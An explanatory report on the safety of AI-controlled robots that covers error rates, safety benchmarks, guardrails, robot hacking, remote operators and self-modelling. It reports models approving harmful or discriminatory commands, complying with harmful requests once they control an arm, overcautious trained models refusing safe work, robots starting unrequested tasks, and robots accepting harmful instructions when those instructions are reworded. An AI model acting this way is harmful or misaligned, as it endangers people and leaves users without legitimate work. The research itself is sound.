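A robot has to be right 99.77% of the time to have an even chance of completing a 300-decision task without a mistake. It can be less accurate if it notices and corrects its mistakes, but current models are uneven at noticing them. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's planning model placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, when guessing would score about 20%. It did much better at finding the moment when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. At a flow of 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres, which is enough to overflow a nearly full cup.

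Hansen and Xu also report that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Yet the model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), advises against relying on it in healthcare or other safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this warning rules out using the model in almost any home where a humanoid could fall on someone.

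A robot working alone also has to recognise when it has no task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that action models start tasks that nobody has requested. With an empty instruction, one model completed its designated task in only 6.5% of runs, but that figure excludes the other things the robot did. The paper argues that a robot should hold still by default if it has no instruction or cannot carry out the one it has. None of the four remedies it examined gave the model an internal representation of whether someone had asked it to act. The problem hardly arises under teleoperation, because an operator with nothing to do leaves the controls alone.

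### Why autonomy is unlike strength

Autonomy affects how likely a hazardous event is, how easily someone can prevent the harm, and how many harmful things a robot might do. It does not make a blow worse, as a stronger arm does. In Barez's example, a robot tilts a kettle the same way over a child's hand as over a mug. A person holding the kettle, or controlling the robot from another room, would see the hand and stop, without needing a rule about hands. A robot that plans and pours by itself lacks that check unless its software performs it.

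People miss dangers too. A supervisor who has watched a robot pour safely a thousand times may not be paying attention the next time, and a remote operator sees only what the cameras show. Software doesn't get bored, so autonomy could lower the risk if the software caught more dangers than the person it replaced.

The second difference is that nobody can write out in advance what an autonomous robot will do. In a kitchen with 50 movable objects and 50 places to put them, there are 2,500 ways to move one object and over six million sequences of two moves. Nearly all are harmless, but a few, such as putting a phone in the washing-up bowl, are obvious mistakes that an engineer might never think to list. A locked door keeps the robot out of the nursery, and its motors limit how hard it can push, but neither stops it from putting the phone in the bowl. Barez concludes that a physical cage cannot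 contain a machine whose behaviour emerges as it works, which is too strong if it means that barriers are useless.

This is why researchers separate semantic safety, or judging an action by its context, from the older problem of avoiding collisions. Kim and colleagues use a finer division:

- *Action safety* means that the robot stays within physical limits on things such as collisions, joint angles and force.
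- *Decision safety* means that the action suits the situation. A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove passes the first test and fails this one.
- *Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time.

In the kettle example, action safety covers moving the arm smoothly, and decision safety covers choosing to pour into the mug rather than onto the person's hand. Human-centred safety covers whether the person at the table can tell that the robot is about to pour and keep her hand away. Semantic safety mostly corresponds to decision safety. Human-centred safety is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on the person as well as the robot.

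### One error in a thousand

Suppose a household robot makes one error per 1,000 actions and carries out 500 actions a day. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a day is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

On average, the robot makes an error every two days. That sounds alarming, but most errors are harmless. The robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, misses a sock or closes its fingers on air. An error usually injures someone only if it coincides with something hot, sharp, heavy or poisonous, or with a person in the wrong place. The number that matters is therefore the harmful share of errors, h. The number of harmful errors in a year is

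365 × 500 × 0.001 × h × (1 − c)

where c is the share that a person or a safety system catches in time. The table assumes that nobody catches any.

| Share of errors that would cause harm | Harmful errors per robot per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18 | 20 days |
| 1 in 100 | 1.8 | 200 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.18 | 5.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.018 | 55 years |

Removing a supervisor who catches nine in ten harmful errors moves the robot up one row. Even the error rate in the bottom row would be uncomfortably high on a national scale, since it would mean five harmful errors a day across 100,000 homes.

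These rates are illustrative, and no one has measured h for a household robot. The value of h also depends on where the robot works, since the same errors would do less harm in a storeroom than in a nursery. Errors also cluster in practice. A robot that cannot detect glass doors will keep walking into the same one, so its errors fall on fewer days, but some of those days are much worse.

### Recognising danger in words and pictures

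The cheapest way to test a robot's judgement is to question the model without using the robot. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, tested several highly rated language models this way in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They described everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, and asked the models to assess or plan what a robot should do. Some of the tasks were harmful, and the researchers based these partly on FBI reports of abuse involving technology.

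King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. Models also discriminated, labelling people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy but not those described as "european" or "able-bodied". One proposed that a robot show disgust towards Christians, Muslims and Jews.

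The study is good evidence that a language model can plan fluently without the judgement that a robot needs. It is weaker evidence about the robots of late 2026. The researchers tested text outputs rather than robots' physical actions, and they first posted the paper in June 2024, so the models are several generations old. The "at least one" criterion also doesn't distinguish a model that wrongly approved one command in a hundred from a model that approved them all.

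Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series measures finer distinctions. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), starts from American hospital reports, such as one about a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The researchers used AI to turn such reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and five people labelled each one. A third part has 164 generated images, each with a limit on what the robot can do, such as a maximum load of 20 kg.

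In September 2025, the best models named the likeliest injury in the written scenarios with 92.3% accuracy on average. They were less accurate at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for predicting how a proposed action would affect the risk and 66% for judging how severe the remaining danger was. Accuracy also fell on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A robot would see something closer to the videos than to the written scenarios, so the 92.3% score is the least relevant to robots. The models did worst at applying a robot's own physical limits. When asked to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, they picked at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

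Newer models rarely accept an openly harmful goal in such tests, but they are poor at deciding what to do instead. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 decisions using AI-generated still images and video-frame sequences, again with no robot. For a still image, the model could proceed, proceed with precautions, refuse or ask a question. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To pass, a model had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step.

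Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, with 56.1% on still images and 61.5% on sequences. It never agreed to a task that the benchmark classed as harmful. It more often erred by being too cautious, choosing another response in 49.2% of the still images where the robot could safely have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra often judged a situation correctly but failed to turn that judgement into a safe action. In sequences that called for precautions, it proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time even after it had chosen the right response and identified the danger.

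Small models did far worse, and a robot with a poor internet connection may have to rely on one. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, agreed to proceed with 24.8% of the harmful tasks shown in still images and 83.5% of those shown in sequences.

Google DeepMind has since introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to an action model and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Parada's announcement describes the test but gives no scores.

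### Judgement with an arm attached

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), models refused, averaged over models and tasks, 73% of harmful requests written as an ordinary user's question and 84% of those written as a request to a robot. When they controlled a simulated robot, refusals fell to 25% for models that wrote control programs and to 18–19% for models that controlled the arm more directly.

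The researchers then ran six of the models on a physical robot. In 612 trials the models refused 18% of the time, compared with 72% in text. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol 76% of them, but neither refused once in their 201 physical trials. A model that fails to refuse may still not cause an injury, because the arm may fumble the task. But these results undermine any safety case that relies on a model's refusals in chat.

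The models had the same list of objects in both settings, so missing information does not explain the gap. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. A typical control loop prompts the model only for the next movement, not for whether to go ahead. When the researchers asked separately whether to go ahead, the model recognised the danger. They tested one model on one robot, and only at the first decision, so it is unclear whether the model would also recognise a danger that appeared halfway through if asked.

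Researchers have also got robots to accept harmful instructions by rewording them. Tests in which the user means no harm are more useful for studying accidents. Zhu and colleagues include many of these in RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 tasks for a simulated arm and 13 for a physical one. In one task, the robot has to move a cup to a coaster on the far side of a laptop. In another, it is lifting a dumbbell into a laundry basket when a cat jumps in. In a third, the user asks it to move a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, then to put the pan in her hands. Other tasks test whether the robot refuses a harmful request or follows instructions planted in the scene.

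Six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, had harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92% on the benchmark. It counts potential harm, such as carrying a knife over a hand, as well as actual damage. The highest figure equals ten harmful runs in 13, so it probably comes from the small set of physical tasks. The researchers also chose tasks that contain a danger, which most household tasks do not. A 9% harm rate on these tasks could therefore correspond to a very low rate per action in a real kitchen, but it does show that the software often misses dangers that a person would have noticed.

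The two studies with physical robots differ on how well simulation predicts real behaviour. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found that each model refused at nearly the same rate in simulation as on the real robot. Zhu and colleagues found that some models worked smoothly around simulated people but became overly cautious around real ones. Both findings may be right, since the first study measured whether models refused harmful requests and the second measured how they worked beside people. Manufacturers should therefore be wary of relying on simulation alone for robots that will share a room with people.

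### Teaching the model, or checking it

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. GRASP Lab's account of the paper lists three lines of defence: written rules in the instructions that the model always receives, safety checks at several stages between request and movement, and training data that includes safety information.

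Training can make a model safer, but it can also make it too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples. The smaller one's score on still images rose from 20.8% to 44.6%, and in the video sequences it went from accepting 78.5% of harmful tasks to accepting none. But both trained models then failed to proceed in 71.9% of the sequences where it was safe to continue, so a robot using either one would be safe mainly because it rarely completed a task.

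The alternative is to check each proposal before the robot acts on it. Kim and colleagues describe two such checkpoints. A *decision gate* examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user a question. An *action gate* examines the motor commands and keeps them within physical limits. A good decision gate also offers a safe way to finish the job. *EMBGuard* (2026) gives the example of a robot about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it, where the remedy is to move the blender first.

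Kim and colleagues also consider a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A crude rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In their design, the robot instead widens its clearance from 0.3 metres, enough to avoid a collision, to 1 metre because of the heat. It also slows down and takes the pan to a more distant surface. The example is only worked out on paper, and the distances are illustrative.

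Zhu and colleagues built and tested gates of this kind. Their system, LEASH, checks the task, then each action, then each step that is hard to undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. Each check produces a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot may proceed only if the score exceeds a threshold. The harm rate fell for all six models, mostly with little loss of completed tasks, and four of them caused no harm on the physical robot. The result is promising, but the test was small. If each of the 13 tasks counts as one independent trial, observing no harm is still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%.

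Slow checks limit what such gates can do. In early trials, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks. A toddler walking at half a metre per second covers ten metres in 20 seconds, so an approval could be out of date before the arm moved. The team switched to faster models that return only a score or a choice. Even a fast gate checks only one moment, so something else has to monitor the room during the movement.

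### Limits that do not depend on the model

Barez argues that a robot should be safe even when its AI is wrong. He proposes zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies a similar principle in software. Its monitor checks a fixed list of conditions before and after every action. If the robot violates one, the monitor halts the task and rejects all later commands from the planner.

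Such limits are easier to verify than a model's judgement, and they are probably the best protection available against blows and crushing. They protect less well against hazards like the kettle. A zone around a child's hand keeps out the robot's arm, but not water splashing from a mug half a metre away or a pan the robot left at the edge of the table ten minutes earlier. A robot also has to detect a person before it can keep its distance, and the detector may itself be a learned model. Some of the most valuable jobs, such as lifting a patient or handing someone a drink, require the arm to enter the zone. Stopping can also be dangerous when a robot has to balance or is carrying something hot.

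A guardrail is an independent check only if it fails for different reasons from the planner. Kim and colleagues say that it should share neither parameters nor training with the model it checks, but concede that this is hard when commercial models learn from overlapping data. LEASH instead gives the planner and all three gates the same written safety policy. This makes them consistent, but all four may miss a danger that the policy omits.

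Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The comparison holds only if the layers fail in different situations. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangers independently will together miss 0.1%. But if all three depend on a camera that steam blinds 5% of the time, they will together miss at least 5%.

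False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than missed dangers. Suppose one in 100 errors is harmful for the robot that performs 500 actions a day. A gate that catches 90% of harmful errors would prevent one about every 220 days. If it also blocked 1% of safe actions, it would interrupt the robot five times a day, or about 1,100 times for every harmful error it caught. Most owners would switch the gate off within a week. Checking only actions that are hard to undo would greatly reduce the interruptions. If ten of the day's actions involve pouring, cutting or letting go of something heavy, the same gate would raise a false alarm about once every ten days. However, it would miss any harm that begins with an action left off the list.

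## Remote access to robots and their data

A network link lets more people use a humanoid's weight and strength. Anyone who wants to misuse a robot without a link has to get into the room with it, but if the robot is online, somebody in another country may be able to look through its cameras, listen through its microphones and move its hands.

Disconnecting the dishwashing humanoid from the network nearly eliminates the risk that strangers will steer it or watch the kitchen through it. The robot can still fall on a toddler, or put a hot pan in the wrong place because of a software error. Its owners also lose software fixes and any remote operator who might have noticed the toddler, and the robot may have to rely on a small onboard model with poorer judgement.

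### What each link gives access to

| Link | Ordinary use | What control of it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Local radio | Setting up the robot from a few metres away | Anything the set-up software can change, on robots nearby |
| Operator's app | Starting tasks, steering, watching the camera | The owner's own view and commands |
| Update server | Repairing and adding software | New behaviour in every robot that accepts the update |
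| Cloud model | Interpreting speech and images, planning | The images and speech it receives, and the choice of the next action |
| Remote human operator | Jobs the software cannot do | Live sight and hearing, and direct use of the hands |

Remote-access links differ most in how many robots they reach. Local radio covers one building at most, while an update server may reach every robot a company has sold. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice from a group that publishes security flaws, warns that someone who controlled Unitree's update system could change robots already in use "at will".

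Attackers could exploit 79% of 1,134 assessed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software over a network or from nearby, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The flaws are listed in a public database that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched in December 2026. The group found confirmed fixes for only half of the 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety. These figures don't measure how often anyone has exploited the flaws.

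### The Unitree takeover

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take complete control of several Unitree robot models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, add a third humanoid, the R1.

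A compromised robot could then take over other Unitree robots nearby without further human action. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), a summary of an article in Tech Times, gives the range as about 30 metres. Robots in a laboratory, a warehouse or a stage show are often that close together, though robots in scattered homes would seldom be. Universities, research institutes and individual developers bought 74% of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025, according to the same summary.

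The researchers' public demonstration only restarted a robot, but even a restart could make a standing humanoid fall on someone.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. A year later, according to Humanoid Guide, independent researchers had not documented a public patch. Unitree may have fixed the flaw without the researchers noticing, but its customers have no independent confirmation.

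In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed separate flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the G1, that gave him control of the computer running its movement, cameras and speakers. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported at the time that owners had no confirmed fixed version to install. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s account of the situation in early December, Unitree fixed part of the problem on its own servers in July and released robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the rest. Laflamme has not checked that release. He believes the takeover could spread between robots, though he tested this on only two in one room. He praised Unitree's quick response, which suggests the company now handles such reports better than it did in 2025.

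Other manufacturers have similar problems. The Danish company Universal Robots patched a critical flaw in the software of its industrial arms in 2026. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* reports that the company and the US cybersecurity agency both published advisories, so customers could find out what to install. The American company Ghost Robotics supplies armed forces with a four-legged robot called the Vision 60. Spain's cybersecurity agency warns that an intruder on the robot's local network could steer it, watch through its cameras and prevent the operator from taking back control. The agency knew of no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

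### What the G1 sends out

On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of the data leaving a G1. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent about 4.6 kilobytes of data on its battery state, body tilt, joint torques and temperatures, active functions and computer load. It did not notify its operator. Mayoral-Vilches' longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), places the receiving servers in China.

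Someone could use these readings to work out when the robot was working and how hard, but not what anyone in the room said. The researchers also found live streams from the microphones, cameras and laser scanner inside the robot, which they argue someone could use for spying. They could not confirm that any sound or pictures went to the servers. Their abstract goes beyond what they measured when it calls the robot a "covert surveillance node", as does Humanoid Guide's summary, which alleges that the G1 regularly transmitted audio and video.

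One measurement is hard to explain, however. A 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes averages about 120 bits per second, but the team measured about 1.03 million bits per second on the main connection. The higher figure may come from a short burst, or the connection may have carried other data. A steady million bits per second would be enough for compressed video, so a longer, independent measurement would be useful.

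Unitree disputes the accusation of spying. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Horrible news*, it says it collects no "private or sensitive data" without the user's authorisation. According to the technology site Pandaily, the company added that its robots work offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's own region. Battery and joint readings could reasonably count as health status, so the two sides disagree more about consent and where the data goes than about what the researchers decoded. Unitree has an interest in the answer, and so does Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company. Humanoid Guide reported in September 2026 that no independent audit had settled the matter.

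A data leak from a humanoid could reveal more than one from a fixed camera. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots can move around and carry a range of sensors, so they can follow people's behaviour where a fixed camera or microphone cannot. A household robot collecting laundry goes into bedrooms that a doorbell camera can't see, and it may also carry infrared and touch sensors.

### How a false signal becomes a movement

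A digital fault injures someone only if it reaches the motors or stops them from working when they should. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, divides a robot into four layers to trace how this happens. The bottom layer is the sensors and motors. The second is the operating system and the software that passes messages between components, the third is the models for perception, planning and control, and the top layer is the cloud services, updates and training data.

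Suppose a humanoid is carrying a tray of hot drinks past someone in a chair when a false signal makes its distance sensor register an object just ahead. The sensor passes on the reading as usual, the perception software adds an obstacle to its map, and the planner, working correctly for that map, triggers an emergency stop. The robot brakes hard, the drinks slide off the tray, and the robot may topple onto the chair. Feng and colleagues describe a similar chain of events that ends with emergency braking for an obstacle that does not exist.

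Everything after the sensor worked as designed, so a more cautious planner would not have helped and might have braked harder. A second sensor of a different type could have shown that the path was clear.

A false command can bypass the planner. Feng and colleagues give the example of a false speed setting that enters through the message-passing software and drives a motor beyond its safe range. Even a planner that can refuse harmful instructions never receives this one, so only a limit closer to the motors can block the movement.

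Feng and colleagues also note that an accidental reflection can cause the same failure as an attack on a sensor. Protection against accidents should therefore work against intruders too, as long as they can't switch it off. In the Siemens team's test cell, an intruder who controlled the G1's own computer might be able to make the robot ignore the safety controller's stop command. A physical switch would still cut the power, but the robot would then fall.

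The survey's chains combine results from separate published experiments, and Feng and colleagues call them illustrative. They make it plausible that a signal could lead to an injury, but they don't show how often this would happen with a humanoid. Tests of complete robots are starting, mostly on a small scale. The Robot Report describes a DEF CON exercise in which researchers examined how digital attacks changed the behaviour of robots, including the small Reachy Mini and LeKiwi.

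### Remote operators in the home

A remote operator can recognise that a bottle holds medicine, or that a child has crawled under the table, when the robot's own software might not, but the operator has to see into the home to do so.

1X built remote operation into its home humanoid NEO, which is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. The company promises the first deliveries in 2026 (*NEO Factory*, 2026). Its head, Bernt Børnich, admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which a person controlled every movement. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle from the fridge and almost fell while closing a dishwasher, so the judgement a human operator adds doesn't necessarily make the robot steadier.

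SMARTmania also describes 1X's safeguards. The operator is an employee in the United States who can connect only after the owner has scheduled a session and admitted them by voice or phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. If the software enforces this limit even when an operator is in control, it also reduces the harm a careless or malicious operator could do.

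The privacy safeguards have gaps. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces does not hide letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. Operators can hear as well as see, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X also uses data from each session to train its AI, though owners can opt out. The company says in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* that it neither sells the data nor builds customer profiles.

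Defenders of the arrangement compare the operator to a cleaner or an electrician, who also sees inside people's homes. The comparison is fair for a scheduled session with an honest employee, except that a cleaner does not normally film the visit for an employer. It does not apply to someone who gains access without permission. If the robot's software controls the lights, the blurring and the forbidden rooms, an intruder who took over that software could disable all three. Børnich acknowledges that some risk of a breach remains. Covering the cameras or switching the robot off between sessions would protect the owner even if the software were compromised, but the robot could not do chores during that time.

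### When every robot has the same fault

A software fault can affect every copy of a robot on the same day, whereas joints wear out and cables break at different times in different robots. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 (Unitree, 2026), and 1X's factory can build 10,000 in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026).

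If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, and the failures are independent, an average of one robot fails per day. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If each robot has the same daily chance of failure, but the cause is a shared fault that affects either all of them or none, the average is still one failure per day. However, all 10,000 robots then fail together about once every 10,000 days, and none fail on the other days.

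Most real faults lie somewhere between these extremes. If N robots each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For this fleet, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about a hundred times larger than it would be with independent failures.

Robots that fail together are much harder to respond to than robots that fail independently, even if the harm to each owner is the same. When failures are independent, the manufacturer can learn from the first and warn other owners, and a hospital can send a spare robot. A shared fault leaves no time for a warning and disables the spare too. If each of five hospital robots is out of action 1% of the time, all five are out at once 1% of the time when their faults are fully shared, but only one ten-billionth of the time when their faults are independent.

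A flaw in Shark robot vacuum cleaners gives an idea of the possible scale of remote access. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher used access to one vacuum to control a second, including its live camera and its map of the home. He owned both machines. In 24 hours he observed more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of them with responses linked to the command feature. These robots were visible on the network but not necessarily hacked, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

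The network also allowed the manufacturer, SharkNinja, to repair the fault quickly. It made the correction on its own servers in July 2026, and owners had to do nothing. Yarbo, another maker of home robots, told customers in May 2026 that they could keep their machines offline but would have to connect them briefly to receive a security update. A robot that never connects is safe from remote strangers but keeps every fault it had when it left the factory. Sending an update to a few robots first would reduce the danger that a faulty update disables the whole fleet, but the others would stay unrepaired for longer.

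The US government has responded by restricting robots according to where they are made. On 28 July, the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of national security risks because government agencies had concluded that hostile actors could use them for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them. The listing names no robot manufacturer, although Humanoid Guide reports that it named Unitree. Country of production is a crude measure of security, because the American Vision 60 also has unfixed flaws. New foreign models generally cannot enter the US market without an exemption, but people may still buy and use models that the FCC has already authorised. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that those models may also receive security updates until 2029.

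## Robots that model their own bodies

If a fall bends a robot's forearm, a motor burns out, or the owner fits a longer gripper, the description of the body that the engineers supplied becomes wrong. Some researchers therefore build robots that learn a *self-model*, an internal representation of their own body and how it moves, and relearn it when it is no longer accurate. The effect of these robots on risk depends on how well the self-model predicts where their parts will be, rather than on the self-awareness that news stories often attribute to them.

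### A function that describes a body

In its most useful form, a self-model is a function. It takes the angles of the robot's joints and a point in space, and returns whether any part of the body would occupy that point:

f(x, y, z, θ₁, …, θₙ) → occupied or empty

The robot does not have to be in that pose, so its software can check a movement before any motor turns. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network of this kind for a robot arm. Strictly, the network returns a distance, which is zero on the surface of the body. The software uses this distance to work out which way to turn the joints to move the arm closer to a target. The network takes up only 1.1 megabytes.

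Ordinary industrial robots also have a body model, which engineers write from the design drawings. *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* (Hu, Yu and Tan, 2024) points out that such models take a lot of work and get less accurate as joints wear or parts break. A self-modelling robot learns its body model from its own movements, so it can relearn the model after wear or damage.

Learning starts with random movement, which researchers call *motor babbling* after the babbling of infants. Cameras record where the body is in each pose while sensors record the joint angles. A training program then adjusts the network until its output fits the recordings. The researchers then test the network on new poses to check that it has not just memorised the recordings.

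To plan a reach, the software starts from thousands of random sets of joint angles and adjusts them until the model places the hand on the target. To avoid an obstacle, it samples points on the obstacle's surface and rejects any pose in which the body would touch any of those points. Preventing the robot from hitting itself takes more information, because a function that reports only whether a point is occupied does not distinguish the left hand from the chest. With a separate model of each part, the software can reject any pose in which two parts would occupy the same point.

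### How a bent forearm shows up

Take a flat arm with a shoulder joint, a 40 cm upper arm, an elbow joint and a 30 cm forearm. If the shoulder is at angle θ₁ and the elbow at θ₂, the hand of an intact arm is at

x = 40 cos θ₁ + 30 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 40 sin θ₁ + 30 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With θ₁ = 30° and θ₂ = 60°, the model places the hand at (34.6, 50.0), in centimetres from the shoulder. Suppose a fall has bent the forearm by 30° at its midpoint. The joint sensors still read 30° and 60°, because the joints are undamaged. But a camera shows the hand at (27.1, 48.0), which is 7.8 cm from the predicted position.

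A single mismatch shows that something has changed, and comparing mismatches across several poses can identify the change. The table gives the distance between the hand's predicted and actual positions for three faults. In the last row, the elbow no longer responds to commands, so the model uses the commanded angle.

| Fault | Elbow command 0° (straight) | Elbow command 90° | Elbow command 120° |
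|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm bent by 30° at its midpoint | 7.8 cm | 7.8 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Upper arm bent by 30° at its midpoint | 25.9 cm | 18.7 cm | 13.7 cm |
| Elbow stuck at 90° | 42.4 cm | 0 cm | 15.5 cm |

A bent forearm shifts the hand by the same distance in every pose. A bend in the upper arm shifts the hand furthest when the arm is straight, because it swings everything beyond the bend. A stuck elbow produces no error when the commanded angle matches the one at which it jammed, so a robot that checked itself in only one pose could miss the fault.

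Chen and colleagues' software diagnoses faults by searching for the joint angles at which the model best matches the body the cameras see, then comparing those angles with the commands. After the researchers unplugged a motor, the inferred angle for that joint was always about 90°, whatever the command. After they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands but the model's shape still didn't match the observed body, which pointed to a changed body rather than a dead motor. They left diagnosing both faults at once for later work.

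The smaller the model's normal error, the smaller the damage a robot can detect. A single reading cannot reveal a bend of less than about 15° in this forearm if the model is usually off by 4 cm, or less than about 2° if it is usually off by 6 mm.

### From a broken leg to a single camera

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and could sense only their angles and its tilt. After each movement, its software produced 15 candidate models of the body, then chose the next movement for which their predictions differed most. After 16 movements, the software had found the right arrangement in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the software estimated the remaining length with an average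 error of 2.2 cm and devised a new way of walking.

A damaged robot needs to choose its movements carefully because it can safely make only a few. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover trying hundreds of thousands of movements "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

The 2006 robot's software started with a list of its parts and some basic physics. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson gave their software neither. It learned to model a four-jointed arm from about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, a Columbia University announcement (Evarts, 2019), reports that after less than 35 hours of training the model agreed with the real arm to within about 4 cm. The arm then picked up objects and dropped them into a container with 100% success when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% when it relied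 on the model alone. This gap is a good argument for continuous sensing in robots near people, however good the self-model is.

Lipson says in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* that the same arm's hand normally landed within 4 cm of the intended point, but landed 16 cm away once the team had fitted a deformed part and the arm no longer matched its model. Relearning took only about a tenth of the original period of random movement, because the software corrected the old model instead of starting from nothing.

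A model that predicts only where the hand will be is of limited use for safety, because the robot could still hit someone with its elbow. In work published in 2022, Chen and colleagues extended the prediction to the whole arm. They surrounded the arm with five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, and the model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace.

Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) gives the learning time as about three hours, but the preprint implies a much longer one. The team recorded 7,888 poses of the real arm at around eight seconds each, which comes to about 17.5 hours before any training. The shorter figure may refer to a different run or to only part of the process, but the longer one is a better guide to how long an owner would have to wait.

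In simulation, the team asked the planner for 100 paths that would take the hand to a ball without touching a 20 cm block. It returned 95 that it classified as collision-free, and 92 of them were. Three collisions in 95 attempts are consistent with a true collision rate of about 1% to 9%. That is good for a model learned without drawings, but it would be poor if the obstacle were a person. After the real arm was damaged, 50 new observations and about eight minutes were enough to make the model match the arm again.

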